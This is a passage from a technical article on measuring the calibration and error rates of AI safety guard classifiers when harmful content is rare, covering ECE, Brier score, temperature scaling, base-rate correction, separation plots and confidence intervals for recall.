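Like AUROC and average precision, the discrimination part of the Brier score depends only on the order of the scores, so halving them doesn't change it. The harm scores become slightly better calibrated, because they were too high and are now too low by a smaller amount. But if a developer kept the threshold at 0.5, the classifier would no longer flag anything.

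### What happens when harm is rare

If one exchange in a thousand is harmful and a classifier gives every exchange a score of 0.001, the classifier is perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of zero. But its AUROC is 0.5, so its scores are useless for telling harmful exchanges from harmless ones.

The opposite failure is more dangerous. Suppose the classifier in the example of a million exchanges scores each of its 10,890 flagged exchanges 0.9 and everything else 0. Only 8.3% of the flagged exchanges are harmful, so 0.9 is about eleven times too high, but the ECE is only 0.009. The gap between a bin's average score and its harmful fraction can't exceed 1, so a bin that holds 0.1% of traffic, which is the share of exchanges that are harmful here, adds at most 0.001 to ECE, however wrong its scores are.

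The Brier score isn't much help either. It is 0.0082 for this classifier and 0.0010 for the useless one, because this classifier's 9,990 confident false alarms add more to the score than the useless one's 1,000 misses. If the developer corrected the two scores to the true frequencies, 0.083 and 0.0001, the Brier score would fall to 0.0009. That is only 7% better than the useless classifier's, although the corrected classifier still gives the higher score to 90% of the harmful content.

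Evaluators can make the estimates steadier by using bins with equal numbers of cases, but these bins don't isolate rare high scores. With ten such bins, the top one would hold 100,000 of the million exchanges, mixing all 10,890 flagged exchanges with 89,110 that scored 0, and ECE would still be 0.009. The choice of bins hardly matters on balanced data. Hu calculated ECE with both kinds of bins for all six general-purpose models, and no result changed by more than 0.003.

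Maximum calibration error, which the survey also lists, is the largest gap in any bin. For the classifier that answers 0.9, it would be 0.82, which is much more informative than 0.009. However, a bin with only one or two cases can determine the result.

Another remedy is to calculate the error separately for harmful and benign cases. For Llama-3.1-8B, Hu found a confidence ECE of 0.030 on harmful items and 0.730 on benign ones, compared with 0.368 for both together. The model flagged 85% of the benign items, usually with high confidence. On traffic that was almost entirely benign, its overall ECE would be close to 0.73 if the benign cases were similar. A large class-wise error shows where the mistakes are, but does not prove that the scores are miscalibrated. If a perfectly calibrated guard scores a group of exchanges at 0.8, its confidence is 0.8 for all of them, but its accuracy is 1 on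 the harmful ones and 0 on the benign ones, so the class-wise errors are 0.2 and 0.8.

Reliability diagrams for rare harms also need logarithmic axes. Suppose a group of 100,000 exchanges with a score of 0.001 contains all 1,000 harmful ones. The true rate in that group is 1%, ten times the score. The point is less than a hundredth of the axis length from the diagonal on linear axes, but a power of ten away on logarithmic axes. A bin with no harmful cases has an observed rate of zero, which a logarithmic axis can't show, so the plot should show the upper end of the bin's confidence interval instead.

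The observed rate in each bin needs a confidence interval. In the top bin of the twelve exchanges, three of four are harmful, and the exact 95% interval for the true rate runs from 19% to 99%. The mean score of 0.953 lies inside it, so this bin alone can't show that the scores are too high. Intervals on the overall ECE help when comparing models. Hu obtained them by resampling the test items 2,000 times. The interval for OLMo-2-7B (0.105 to 0.153) is far below the one for Llama-3.1-8B (0.343 to 0.395) but overlaps the one for Qwen2.5-32B (0.110 to 0.145).

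### How well guard models are calibrated

Liu and colleagues measured the expected calibration error (ECE) of nine guard models on twelve benchmarks, grouping predictions by confidence into 15 bins. WildGuard had the lowest average ECE on prompts, at 14.4%, and MD-Judge had the lowest on responses, at 11.4%. They describe any ECE above 10% as poor. Six of the nine guards tended to be overconfident, and several of these made most of their predictions with confidence above 90%.

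The averages depend heavily on the test sets. WildGuard's ECE on prompts ranged from 4.4% to 33.8%, with the lowest value on SimpleSafetyTests, where all 100 prompts are harmful. On such a set, a guard that confidently calls everything unsafe has an ECE near zero. The HarmBench prompt set also contains only harmful prompts. Without these two sets, WildGuard's average would be 18.1%, and one of the two Aegis guards would have the lowest average, at 15.5%.

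On prompts written to get round safeguards, Liu and colleagues report an F1 of 92.8% for WildGuard but an ECE of 34.9%. They take this as evidence that a strong classifier can still give unreliable probabilities. That is true in general, but the two figures are hard to reconcile with the overconfidence they describe elsewhere. An F1 of 92.8% means that at least 86.6% of the verdicts were right. Overconfidence can't add more to ECE than the share of wrong verdicts, which is at most 13.4 points. The remaining 21.5 points or more would have to come from verdicts that were right more often than WildGuard's confidence implied. Either WildGuard was badly underconfident on these prompts, or the two figures were calculated from different labels.

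Calibration also varied with the model that wrote the reply. The first Llama Guard had an ECE of 10.5% on replies from Llama 2 and 49.4% on replies from Solar. Chance must have inflated both figures, because the groups had only 69 and 45 replies spread over 15 bins, but the difference is still large.

Newer guards do better on some tests. *Safety Reconstructed* introduces LLaDA-Guard, which works without a verdict token, and compares it with twelve other guards on seven test sets. The table shows some of the averages. Negative log-likelihood (NLL) is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the guard gave to the true label.

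| Guard | ECE | Brier score | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 8.8% | 0.085 | 0.33 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 9.5% | 0.098 | 0.47 |
| WildGuard 7B | 10.9% | 0.104 | 0.48 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 12.7% | 0.127 | 1.69 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 13.8% | 0.113 | 0.48 |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 25.8% | 0.207 | 0.63 |

LLaDA-Guard has the best result on all three measures, but its lead over Llama Guard 3 in ECE is small, and the averages have no uncertainty intervals. LLaDA-Guard also needs several passes over the text for each verdict. An ablation in *Safety Reconstructed* asks the same model for a plain verdict and finds lower F1 and AUPRC, but it doesn't compare calibration. LLaDA-Guard's better calibration could therefore come partly from the underlying model.

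One measure isn't enough to judge a guard's scores. Llama Guard 4 has about average ECE, but its NLL is far worse than the 0.69 that a guard would get by answering 0.5 every time, probably because it makes some mistakes with extreme confidence. NLL's penalty for a confident mistake has no upper limit. A harmful exchange with a score of one in a million adds 13.8 to the sum that is averaged to give NLL, but only 1 to the equivalent sum for the Brier score.

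*Safety Reconstructed* also measures the overconfident error rate, the share of all cases that a guard gets wrong with a confidence above 90%. In the twelve exchanges, the only such error is the benign exchange scored 0.97, so the rate is 1 in 12. LLaDA-Guard has a low rate and a low ECE, while Qwen3Guard, which has the highest AUPRC, is substantially worse on both. The rate is useful because reviewers who see only cases with low-confidence scores will never see these errors. But like ECE, it barely reflects misses when harm is rare. At a base rate of 0.1%, a guard that missed every harmful exchange with complete confidence would add only 0.1 percentage points to its rate, so misses and false alarms should be reported separately.

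Calibration can fail badly when the input takes an unfamiliar form. In *UNIGUARD*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) tested guards on records of AI agents using tools and on cases where the guard must apply a policy supplied with the input. Every public guard had an ECE above 30% on at least one of the three test sets. Their own small guard averaged 7.9%. They trained it on several versions of each case, such as a prompt, a conversation and an agent's record. The training pushes the guard's confidence in one version towards the average probability it assigns to the correct label in the others, and penalises overconfidence more than underconfidence.

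ECE figures from different papers aren't comparable, even for the same guard and test set. For Qwen3Guard-0.6B on OpenAI's moderation set, Pham and colleagues report 4.5% and *Safety Reconstructed* reports 28.8%. *Safety Reconstructed* ran the guard in its "strict" mode, which may explain much of the difference. For WildGuard on the same set, Liu and colleagues report 33.8% and *Safety Reconstructed* reports 20.6%.

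### Temperature scaling and contextual calibration

The simplest repair for overconfidence is the one that Hu used, temperature scaling. With *d* for the difference between the logits of "unsafe" and "safe", and *T* for the constant that divides it, called the temperature, the formula is

new score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*d*/*T*))

A logit difference of 3 gives a score of 0.95 when the temperature *T* is 1, and 0.73 when *T* is 3. The developer chooses the *T* that gives the lowest negative log-likelihood on a labelled validation set. In Hu's study, the best temperatures for general-purpose models ranged from 2.7 to 9.0.

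Temperature scaling works much better when the validation set resembles the test set. Hu got the large reductions in ECE mentioned earlier by fitting each temperature on half of the items and testing it on the other half. Liu and colleagues fitted theirs on the 450 prompts of XSTest and applied them to every dataset. WildGuard's average ECE on prompts fell only from 14.4% to 14.0%, and MD-Judge's on responses rose from 11.4% to 14.5%. Part of the difference may be due to the models, since Hu's were very overconfident and had more room to improve. Pham and colleagues also fitted a temperature on their own data, but still found an average ECE of 18.5% on the unfamiliar inputs.

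Temperature scaling moves every score towards 0.5, which is the wrong direction for most traffic when harm is rare. If a million exchanges each had a score of 0.001 and 1,000 of them were harmful, the scores would predict the right total. With *T* at 3, each score would become 0.091, and the predicted total would be about 91,000. Temperature scaling also can't correct an overall bias towards "safe" or "unsafe". Platt scaling, the usual remedy, rescales the logit difference and adds a constant to it.

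Contextual calibration tries to remove a guard's bias toward one label without using labelled data. The developer gives the guard an empty input, such as a single space, and records the probability of each label. For each real input, the developer divides each label's probability by its probability on the empty input, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Liu and colleagues found that this lowered the average ECE on prompts for five of six guards, and they recommend it for prompts when there is no validation set.

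Much of that success comes from the two sets that contain only harmful prompts. On the other five sets, contextual calibration improved the average for only two of the six guards. WildGuard gives a prompt containing only a space a 99.5% chance of being safe, so the method multiplies its odds of "unsafe" by about 200, and any prompt with an original score above roughly 0.005 becomes "unsafe". This lowered WildGuard's ECE to 0.1% and 0.2% on the two harmful-only sets, but raised it from 33.8% to 58.7% on OpenAI's moderation set, where 31% of the prompts are unsafe. A guard can reasonably call an empty message safe, so the tendency that the method removes isn't always an error.

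Liu and colleagues also tried batch calibration, which divides the guard's probabilities by their averages over a batch of unlabelled test cases. This treats any imbalance in the batch as bias in the guard. On the harmful-only sets, it raised WildGuard's ECE from 4.4% to 25.2% and from 6.3% to 30.6%. Real traffic has the opposite imbalance, since most of it is safe. If the average unsafe probability were 1%, the method would multiply the odds of "unsafe" by 99.

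### Correcting for a different base rate

A guard that learned from equal numbers of safe and unsafe prompts can be calibrated on that mix and badly wrong on real traffic. If both base rates are known, the correction is exact. Bayes' rule in terms of odds is

odds of harm given the text = likelihood ratio of the text × π / (1 − π)

where π is the base rate and the likelihood ratio is how much more often such a text occurs among harmful exchanges than among benign ones. Only the last factor depends on the base rate. To move from an old base rate π₀ to a new one π₁, the developer therefore replaces that factor:

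new odds = old odds × [π₁ / (1 − π₁)] / [π₀ / (1 − π₀)]

A score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1. If the guard was trained on data with a 50% base rate of harm and the real rate is 0.1%, the new odds are 9 × (1/999), or about 0.009, and the corrected score is 0.9%. Only an original score of 0.999 would correspond to a 50% chance of harm in real traffic.

In logits, the correction adds a constant, here −6.9. LLaDA-Guard's formula for turning its comparison of the two labels into a probability assumes equal base rates, so anyone who wants real probabilities from it must add this constant.

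The correction requires that the original scores are calibrated at the old base rate, that the developer knows both rates, and that the harmful and benign exchanges are each of the same kind as before. Builders of guard models often mix training data from many sources, sometimes unpublished, so even the old rate may be unknown. A labelled sample of the actual traffic avoids this problem if it contains enough harmful cases.

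Small errors near the top of the scale also become large ones. If the real rate of harm is 0.1%, an original score of 0.999 means a 50% chance of harm, and a score of 0.9999 means a 91% chance. Scores that cluster at 1, as those of some reasoning guards do, can't separate these two cases.

### Thresholds from costs

Calibrated scores let a developer calculate a threshold from the costs of the two errors. Suppose that a miss is λ times as bad as a false alarm and that correct decisions cost nothing. If an exchange has a probability *p* of being harmful, passing it has an expected cost of λ*p*, while flagging it has an expected cost of 1 − *p*. Flagging is cheaper when λ*p* is greater than 1 − *p*, which means when

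*p* > 1 / (1 + λ)

If a miss is as bad as 100 false alarms, the developer should flag anything with more than about a 1% chance of harm. The base rate doesn't appear in the formula because a calibrated probability already reflects it. The table shows the threshold for several values of λ, and the equivalent threshold on scores that were calibrated at a base rate of 50% but are used where the base rate is 0.1%.

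| False alarms as bad as one miss (λ) | Threshold on corrected scores | Same threshold on original scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.999 |
| 10 | 0.091 | 0.990 |
| 100 | 0.0099 | 0.909 |
| 999 | 0.001 | 0.5 |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 0.091 |

A developer who leaves such a guard's threshold at 0.5 therefore acts as if one miss were as bad as 999 false alarms. That weighting may be right for a request about a biological weapon, but it is hard to defend for mild profanity.

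Hu compares models by their weighted error, (1 − π) × FPR + π × λ × miss rate, where π is the base rate of harmful content and λ is the weight of a miss relative to a false alarm. Hu recommends OLMo-2-7B when at most 5% of content is harmful. At exactly 5%, with both errors weighted equally, the weighted error is 0.120 for OLMo and 0.181 for the more accurate Qwen2.5-32B, but it would be only 0.05 for a classifier that flagged nothing. At that base rate, OLMo does better than no moderation only when a miss counts as more than about four false alarms. At a base rate of 0.1%, a miss must count as more than about 213. Each model in the comparison reports the more likely label. Correcting the scores for the base rate and setting a threshold based on λ could change which model has the lowest weighted error.

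### If only the threshold matters

A classifier that only blocks or passes content arguably doesn't need calibrated scores. The developer can set the threshold by counting, as in the earlier method for a fixed FPR, which works whether or not the scores are calibrated. A well-calibrated model can also perform poorly at this task. OLMo had the lowest ECE of the five models that Hu ranked, but missed 54% of the harmful items.

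The objection is correct for a single automatic decision with a limit on false alarms, because setting a threshold by counting benign traffic requires fewer assumptions than calculating it from a formula. The objection is weaker when the costs or the base rate change. A developer with calibrated scores can then calculate the new threshold, but one who sets thresholds by cost and has only a ranking needs fresh labelled data to find it.

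Calibration also helps keep the human review workload close to what was planned. Pham and colleagues chose a confidence threshold at which their guard would decide at least 80% of the development cases and send the rest to reviewers. On three unfamiliar test sets, a version trained without their calibration method decided only 34% to 42% of cases, so reviewers would have had about three times the planned work. The version trained with the method decided 73% to 78%.

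This supports calibration less strongly than it seems. The share of cases above a threshold depends on how the scores are spread, and a guard can keep that share steady even if its probabilities are inaccurate. The uncalibrated version also had a higher F1 on the cases it decided (87.5 compared with 75.0 on the agent records), probably because it decided only the easy ones. Pham and colleagues don't compare the two versions at the same share of cases decided. That comparison would show whether calibration improved the choice of cases for review or only their number.

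## Separation plots and other ways of drawing the scores

A separation plot is a strip of all cases in order of score, each coloured by its true outcome, usually with the score drawn as a line on top. It shows both the order and the values of the scores for every case, whereas ROC curves use only the order and reliability diagrams merge the cases into bins.

Greenhill, Ward and Sacks introduced the plot to political science in *The Separation Plot* (2011), for models that predict whether an event will happen. They compared it with the percentage of cases predicted correctly (accuracy), the Brier score and the ROC plot. In their view, it is easier to explain to a general audience and doesn't depend on a threshold, which analysts often choose arbitrarily. Of the three alternatives, only accuracy depends on a chosen threshold, since a ROC curve covers every threshold and the Brier score uses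 none. Developers of safety classifiers don't seem to use separation plots, although the plots work for any classifier with scores between 0 and 1.

### Drawing the strip

The construction has four steps:

1. Put the cases in order of score, with the lowest on the left.
2. Draw each case as a vertical stripe of the same width, dark for harmful and pale for benign.
3. Draw the scores as a line across the strip, with 0 at the bottom and 1 at the top.
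4. Add up the scores, which gives the expected number of harmful cases, and put a marker that many cases from the right-hand end.

For the twelve exchanges, with # for a harmful stripe, a dot for a benign one and o for the score, the plot looks like this:

```
0.8-1.0  . . . . . . # . o o o o
0.6-0.8  . . . . . . o o # # . #
0.4-0.6  . . . . . o # . # # . #
0.2-0.4  . . . o o . # . # # . #
0.0-0.2  o o o . . . # . # # . #
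Marker              ^
```

The stripes show the ranking. A perfect classifier would put all four harmful stripes at the right-hand end, but here two benign stripes are mixed in with them. Moving those two to the left of every harmful stripe takes four swaps of adjacent stripes, one for each wrongly ordered pair, so AUROC is 28/32. A threshold is a vertical cut through the strip. At a threshold of 0.8, three harmful stripes and one benign stripe are to the right of the cut, so precision is 75%. The fourth harmful stripe is to the left of the cut, so the classifier misses it.

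The line shows the classifier's confidence. Both stray benign stripes are mistakes, but the classifier is much more confident in the one where the line is at 0.97 than in the one where it is at 0.70. A line that stays low and then rises steeply means that the classifier is rarely uncertain, whether or not it is correct.

The marker shows overall miscalibration. The scores add up to 6.18, so the marker goes six cases from the right, but only four exchanges are harmful. This is weak evidence of miscalibration, because four or fewer would be harmful about 7% of the time if the scores were true probabilities and the exchanges were independent.

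Tied scores can make a separation plot misleading. If a classifier gave all twelve exchanges a score of one third, and the data file listed the benign ones first, the stripes would appear in perfect order even though the classifier can't tell the exchanges apart. *Separation Plots* (Greenhill, Ward and Sacks, 2023), the manual for the R package by the plot's inventors, explains that the software shuffles the cases by default to prevent this. The order within a group of ties then means nothing, which matters for reasoning guards that give almost every case a score of 0 or 1.

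The package can also handle more than two outcomes by drawing a separate strip for each. That would suit a guard that gives a probability for each category of harm, or a refusal judge with a third label for ambiguous replies.

### Halving the scores

When every score is halved, the stripes stay where they are:

```
0.8-1.0  . . . . . . # . # # . #
0.6-0.8  . . . . . . # . # # . #
0.4-0.6  . . . . . . # . o o o o
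0.2-0.4  . . . . . o o o # # . #
0.0-0.2  o o o o o . # . # # . #
Marker                    ^
```

The line now stops just below 0.5, and the marker has moved from six cases to three. A developer who looked only at the stripes would see no difference between the two classifiers.

Not all software draws both the line and the marker. ArviZ, a Python library for Bayesian statistics, leaves them out unless the user asks for them, so its default plot shows ranking but not calibration. The R package draws the line but not the marker. The DSEPARATIONPLOT procedure in Genstat, a commercial statistics program, draws both.

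### When the marker is right by accident

The marker compares the expected number of harmful exchanges with the actual number, so errors in opposite directions can cancel. Suppose a classifier gives 1,000 exchanges in a million a score of 0.9 and the rest a score of 0.0001. The expected number is then 900 + 99.9, or about 1,000. If 1,000 exchanges are harmful, the marker is in the right place, even if only 500 of them are among the high scores. In that case, the classifier is badly overconfident at both ends, because the scores of 0.9 should have been 0.5 and the scores of 0.0001 should have been about 0.0005.

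The marker can also be right because of how the developer fitted the model. Maximum likelihood sets the constant term of a logistic regression so that the scores on the training data add up to exactly the number of events. Platt scaling works in the same way, so the marker will be right on the examples used for the scaling, however poor the scores are. The marker is therefore informative only on new data.

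Ward, Metternich and colleagues (2013), in *Learning from the Past and Stepping into the Future*, used separation plots to judge a model that forecasts civil wars by country and month. For 2001 to 2010, the years they used to fit the model, it predicted 2,461 country-months of civil war, and there were 2,468. For 2011, which the model had not seen, it predicted 255, and there were 286. (Their text says that the model over-predicts in 2011, but these figures show the opposite.)

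The marker is more useful for an older model that Ward and colleagues tested. Over ten years, the model's probabilities added up to 81 new civil wars, but only 33 began, so a marker would have been far to the left of where it should be. The model's Brier score of 0.029 looks good, but it is worse than the 0.0245 that would come from giving every country-year a probability of about 2.5%, the share in which wars began. This supports Greenhill, Ward and Sacks's doubts about Brier scores, although reporting the baseline would also have solved the problem.

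### A good strip with important misses

Ward and colleagues concluded from the stripes that their own model fitted the 2011 data very well, and its AUROC was 0.97. Most of the 286 country-months of war, however, belonged to wars that were already under way, which are much easier to predict than new ones. In the months when the five new wars began, the model gave these probabilities:

| Country | Probability in the month the war began |
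|---|---|
| Côte d'Ivoire | 0.271 |
| Senegal | 0.260 |
| Nigeria | 0.115 |
| Syria | 0.005 |
| Libya | 0.004 |

Ward and colleagues accept that the model therefore performs less well than the overall statistics suggest. The strip would not make this obvious. Going by their counts at different thresholds, about 380 of roughly 2,000 country-months scored 0.1 or more. The first three wars would therefore be in the right-hand fifth of the strip, which looks respectable, and only the line would show how low their scores were. The stripes for Syria and Libya would be further left, but they are thin and would be easy to overlook among 2,000.

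A test set for a harm classifier can have the same weakness. If most of its harmful prompts are variations on a few known jailbreaks, the strip will look excellent even if the classifier misses every new kind of attack. The R package can flag chosen cases on the strip, so a developer could mark the new attacks and see where they rank.

### When harmful cases are rare

The plot works badly on traffic like the million exchanges. The R package draws it nine inches wide, which is 2,700 dots across at 300 dots per inch, so each dot has to represent about 370 exchanges.

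The classifier in that example flags 10,890 exchanges, of which 900 are harmful. The flagged exchanges take up only the last 2.5 millimetres of the strip, and how they look depends on which stripes the software draws last. The R package and Genstat both put the positive cases on top by default when they draw the cases as lines. With about 31 harmful exchanges per dot, the end of the strip would be solid dark, as if every flag were correct, although the precision is 8.3%. If the benign stripes were on top, the harmful ones would disappear.

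The marker is also hard to read. If the classifier gives each flagged exchange a score of 0.9 and everything else 0, the scores add up to 9,801, almost ten times the real number of harmful exchanges, but the marker would be only two millimetres from its proper place on the strip. Printing the two totals beside the plot solves this.

The simplest remedy for the stripes is to enlarge the top of the ranking. A strip of the 2,700 highest scores has one dot per exchange, and its dark share is the precision a team would get by reviewing exactly those exchanges. The strip doesn't show recall because it omits harmful exchanges with lower scores, so the caption should state how many it omits.

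Another remedy is to plot all 1,000 harmful exchanges and only one in a hundred of the benign ones. That leaves about 11,000 stripes, 9% of them harmful. The sample still covers the whole ranking, but the marker is now wrong. Suppose the scores are perfectly calibrated, at 0.083 for the flagged exchanges and 0.0001 for the others. On the full million they add up to 1,000, the number of harmful exchanges. On the sample they add up to only about 84, so the classifier would seem to understate harm by a factor of twelve.

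Counting each sampled benign exchange a hundred times brings the total back to 1,000. The developer can instead correct the scores for the different base rate, which here multiplies the odds of every score by 100. The two scores become 0.90 and 0.01, and the scores summed across the sample total 1,000. The second method also corrects the line, which would otherwise lie almost flat along the bottom of the strip even though 9% of the exchanges in it are harmful.

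Plotting a random sample of all cases does not work when harm is rare. The R function *separation plot*, for example, plots a random 1,000 cases when given more than that. A sample of that size from the million exchanges would contain one harmful exchange on average, and more than a third of samples would contain none.

Genstat also offers banded versions, which draw a separate graph for each true outcome and colour the cases by score instead. By default there are ten bands, from 0–0.1 to 0.9–1. If each digit stands for a band, with 0 for the lowest and 9 for the highest, the harm scores of the twelve exchanges look like this:

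```
Harmful  6 9 9 9
Benign   0 0 1 2 3 4 7 9
```

Giving the 1,000 harmful exchanges their own graph keeps them visible despite their rarity. The share of the harmful graph in the upper bands is recall, and the share of the benign graph in those bands is the FPR. But the graphs no longer show precision, because 900 correct flags fill nine tenths of one graph while 9,990 false alarms fill a hundredth of the other.

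Ten equal bands are also too coarse for calibrated scores when harm is rare. Scores of 0.083 and 0.0001 both fall into the lowest band, so they would have the same colour, even though the first means a risk about 800 times as high. A hundred equal bands would separate them.

### Binned residual plots

The statistician Andrew Gelman compares the separation plot to a graph of observed against predicted values that uses colour instead of the vertical axis to show the observed values. He thought it could be useful, including for models with more than two categories, but he recommends binned residual plots for checking how well a model fits.

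A residual is the outcome (1 or 0) minus the score. The analyst groups cases with similar scores and plots the average residual in each bin against the average score. If the scores are calibrated, the points scatter around zero, and about 95% of them should lie within two standard errors of it. For a bin of *n* cases with scores *s*, the standard error is √(Σ *s*(1 − *s*)) / *n*. The four bins used earlier for the reliability diagram give these results:

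| Scores | Exchanges | Average residual | Two standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.25 | 4 | −0.09 | 0.28 |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | 2 | −0.35 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 2 | −0.15 | 0.67 |
| 0.75 to 1 | 4 | −0.20 | 0.21 |

All four averages are negative, so the scores are too high throughout the range, but none is outside its limits. The limits are only rough for such small bins, but unlike the separation plot, they show how little we can conclude from twelve cases.

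The averages are the signed gaps from the reliability diagram, so the two plots contain much the same information. But the residual plot turns the diagonal into a horizontal line at zero, so the analyst can stretch the vertical axis to show small gaps. The horizontal axis can also be something other than the score, such as the length or language of the prompt, which could show, for example, that a guard's scores are too high only for long prompts.

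When harm is rare, the plot also needs to show residuals in units of their standard error. In an earlier example, a group of 100,000 exchanges with a score of 0.001 contained 1,000 harmful ones. The group's average residual is only 0.009, which would be invisible next to a bin of false alarms with a residual near −0.8. But it is 90 times its standard error of 0.0001, so the group would stand out on the rescaled plot. Rescaling would also magnify differences that are too small to matter in practice.

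Like any method that uses bins, a residual plot can hide a single serious error among many correct verdicts. An alternative is to draw a separate bar for each case, with a height equal to the case's contribution to the negative log-likelihood, −ln *p*. Among the twelve exchanges, the benign one with a score of 0.97 has a bar of height 3.5, more than half the total height of all twelve bars.

### Histograms by class

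A histogram by class counts harmful and benign exchanges separately in each range of scores. It is the most direct way to see polarised scores, because the bars pile up at the two ends.

The analyst has to choose whether the bars show counts or shares of each class. *Assessing models for genetic prediction of complex traits*, which compares ways of displaying such results, plots densities, so that each class has the same total area. It points out that this masks the imbalance between the classes and makes their shapes comparable. With the same four bins, the twelve exchanges come out as follows:

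| Scores | Harmful | Benign | Share of harmful | Share of benign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.25 | 0 | 4 | 0% | 50% |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | 0 | 2 | 0% | 25% |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 1 | 1 | 25% | 12.5% |
| 0.75 to 1 | 3 | 1 | 75% | 12.5% |

In the top bin, the harmful bar is three times as high as the benign one when the bars show counts, and six times as high when they show shares of each class. The plot of shares gives recall and the FPR directly. At a threshold of 0.75, they are 75% and 12.5%. The odds of harm here are 3 to 1 rather than 6 to 1 because they also depend on the base rate.

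The difference is far greater when harm is rare. For the million exchanges, 90% of the harmful class and 1% of the benign class have high scores, so a histogram of shares makes the classifier look excellent, although it raises eleven false alarms for each correct flag. A histogram of counts shows this imbalance but is almost unreadable. If the bar for the 989,010 benign exchanges with low scores were ten centimetres high, the bar for the false alarms would be one millimetre high and the bar for the correct flags less than a tenth of that. A logarithmic axis for the counts makes all three bars visible.

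Bin width also affects the picture. In the genetic study, wide bins hid finer differences between the two classes and made them look more alike. A histogram of harm scores with a top bin from 0.9 to 1 would merge scores of 0.91 and 0.9999, which can mean very different chances of harm at a low base rate.

### Five displays and four changes

The table below compares the displays on the twelve exchanges after four separate changes. The first halves all the scores, and the second replaces each benign exchange with ten copies. The third raises the score of one benign exchange from 0.97 to 0.999, which puts a confident error at the top of the ranking. The fourth pushes scores towards 0 and 1 by cubing their odds, which turns 0.7 into 0.93 and 0.3 into 0.07 without changing their order.

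Only the separation plot changes visibly in all four cases, which is a good reason to use it on small test sets. Its marker fails to show the change in the last case, because the sum of the scores barely moves, from 6.18 to 6.02, as high scores rise and low ones fall. On a million exchanges, a single pale stripe would be invisible unless the developer enlarged the top of the ranking. At that size, a ROC curve with one logarithmic axis and a reliability diagram with two would be more useful than an ordinary separation plot.

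| Display | All scores halved | Ten times as many benign exchanges | One confident error at the top | Scores pushed to the extremes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROC curve | No change | No change | Recall at an FPR of zero falls from 25% to 0% | No change, unless rounding creates ties |
| Precision-recall curve | No change | Precision at 75% recall falls from 75% to 23% | Precision at 25% recall falls from 100% to 50% | No change, unless rounding creates ties |
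| Reliability diagram, four bins | Points move left, and the highest ends up above the diagonal | Highest point falls from 75% harmful to 23% | Highest point moves right by 0.007 | Middle points vanish, and the highest falls from 75% harmful to 67% |
| Separation plot | Same stripes; line at half its height; marker moves from 6 to 3 | Harmful share of the strip falls from 33% to 5%; marker at 31, with 4 harmful | Last stripe on the right becomes pale; line and marker barely move | Same stripes; line becomes a steep step; marker stays at 6 |
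| Histogram by class, as shares, four bins | All bars move below 0.5 | No change | No change | Middle bins empty |

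## Estimating error rates when harmful cases are few

Test sets for rare harms often contain only a few dozen harmful cases, so a classifier's measured recall can be several percentage points too high or too low by chance. Once the classifier is in use, reviewers usually see only the exchanges it flags, so nobody counts the harmful ones it misses.

### How far to trust a measured recall

Suppose a classifier catches 45 of 50 harmful prompts, a recall of 90%. Another 50 prompts of the same kind would probably give a slightly different figure. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty. It comes from a method whose intervals contain the true value in about 95% of repeated samples. Wilson's formula works well for proportions:

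(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Here *p* is the measured recall, *n* is the number of harmful prompts and *z* is 1.96. For a classifier that catches 45 of 50 harmful prompts, Wilson's formula gives an interval of 79% to 96%. A simpler formula found in many textbooks, *p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), gives 82% to 98%. The simpler formula fails for a classifier that catches all 50, because it gives an interval of zero width, whereas Wilson's gives 93% to 100%.

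| Harmful prompts | Caught | 95% interval for recall |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 60% to 98% |
| 50 | 45 | 79% to 96% |
| 200 | 180 | 85% to 93% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 88% to 92% |

Halving the width of the confidence interval for recall takes about four times as many harmful prompts. Adding benign prompts doesn't help, so a test set of 10,000 prompts with 50 harmful ones estimates recall no more precisely than the 50 alone.

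If a second classifier catches 40 of the same 50 prompts, its interval is 67% to 89%, which overlaps the first classifier's. The overlap doesn't settle which is better. Both classifiers saw the same prompts, so the useful evidence is in the prompts on which they disagree. Suppose the first classifier caught everything the second did and five more. If the two were equally good, all five disagreements would favour the same classifier only 6% of the time. But the totals would also be 45 and 40 if the first caught ten prompts that the second missed and missed five that the second caught. A split at least that uneven would happen about 30% of the time if the classifiers were equally good. Readers can't tell these cases apart if a paper gives only the two recalls.

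### Showing that false alarms are rare

A classifier that raises no false alarms in a test may still have an FPR above zero. If the true FPR is *f*, the chance of seeing no false alarms in *n* benign cases is (1 − *f*)^*n*. This chance falls to 5% when *f* is about 3/*n*, so 3/*n* is an upper bound on the FPR with 95% confidence (the rule of three).

Showing that the FPR is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 benign cases if there are no false alarms, about 4,700 if there is one, and about 6,300 if there are two. Anthropic's classifier for conversations about nuclear weapons raised no false alarms in its test, but if about 73% of the test's roughly 300 prompts were harmful, only about 80 were benign. Zero false alarms in 80 benign cases is compatible with an FPR of almost 4%.

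The same arithmetic limits how precisely a paper can estimate recall at a fixed FPR. On a test set with 250 safe prompts, a 1% limit allows two false alarms, so the threshold goes just above the third-highest safe score, and two or three unusual prompts determine its position. Across many different sets of 250 safe prompts, the true FPR at the chosen threshold would average 1.2% and would fall between about 0.25% and 2.9% in 95% of the sets. On the million exchanges, that range corresponds to about 2,500 to 29,000 false alarms, although a paper would label all of these thresholds "1% FPR". The reported recall is uncertain both because the threshold varies this much and because recall is itself estimated from a sample.

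### Near-duplicate prompts

All of these formulas assume that the cases are independent, meaning that the result on one doesn't help predict the result on another. Test sets for rare harms often break this assumption because their builders create many cases by rewording a few harmful requests.

Suppose the 50 harmful prompts are really ten requests, each worded five ways. If the classifier always treats the five wordings alike, the test contains ten pieces of information and not 50. Catching 45 prompts means catching nine requests out of ten, and the interval widens from 79–96% to 60–98%. In less extreme cases, one can estimate the effective number of cases:

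effective *n* = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ)

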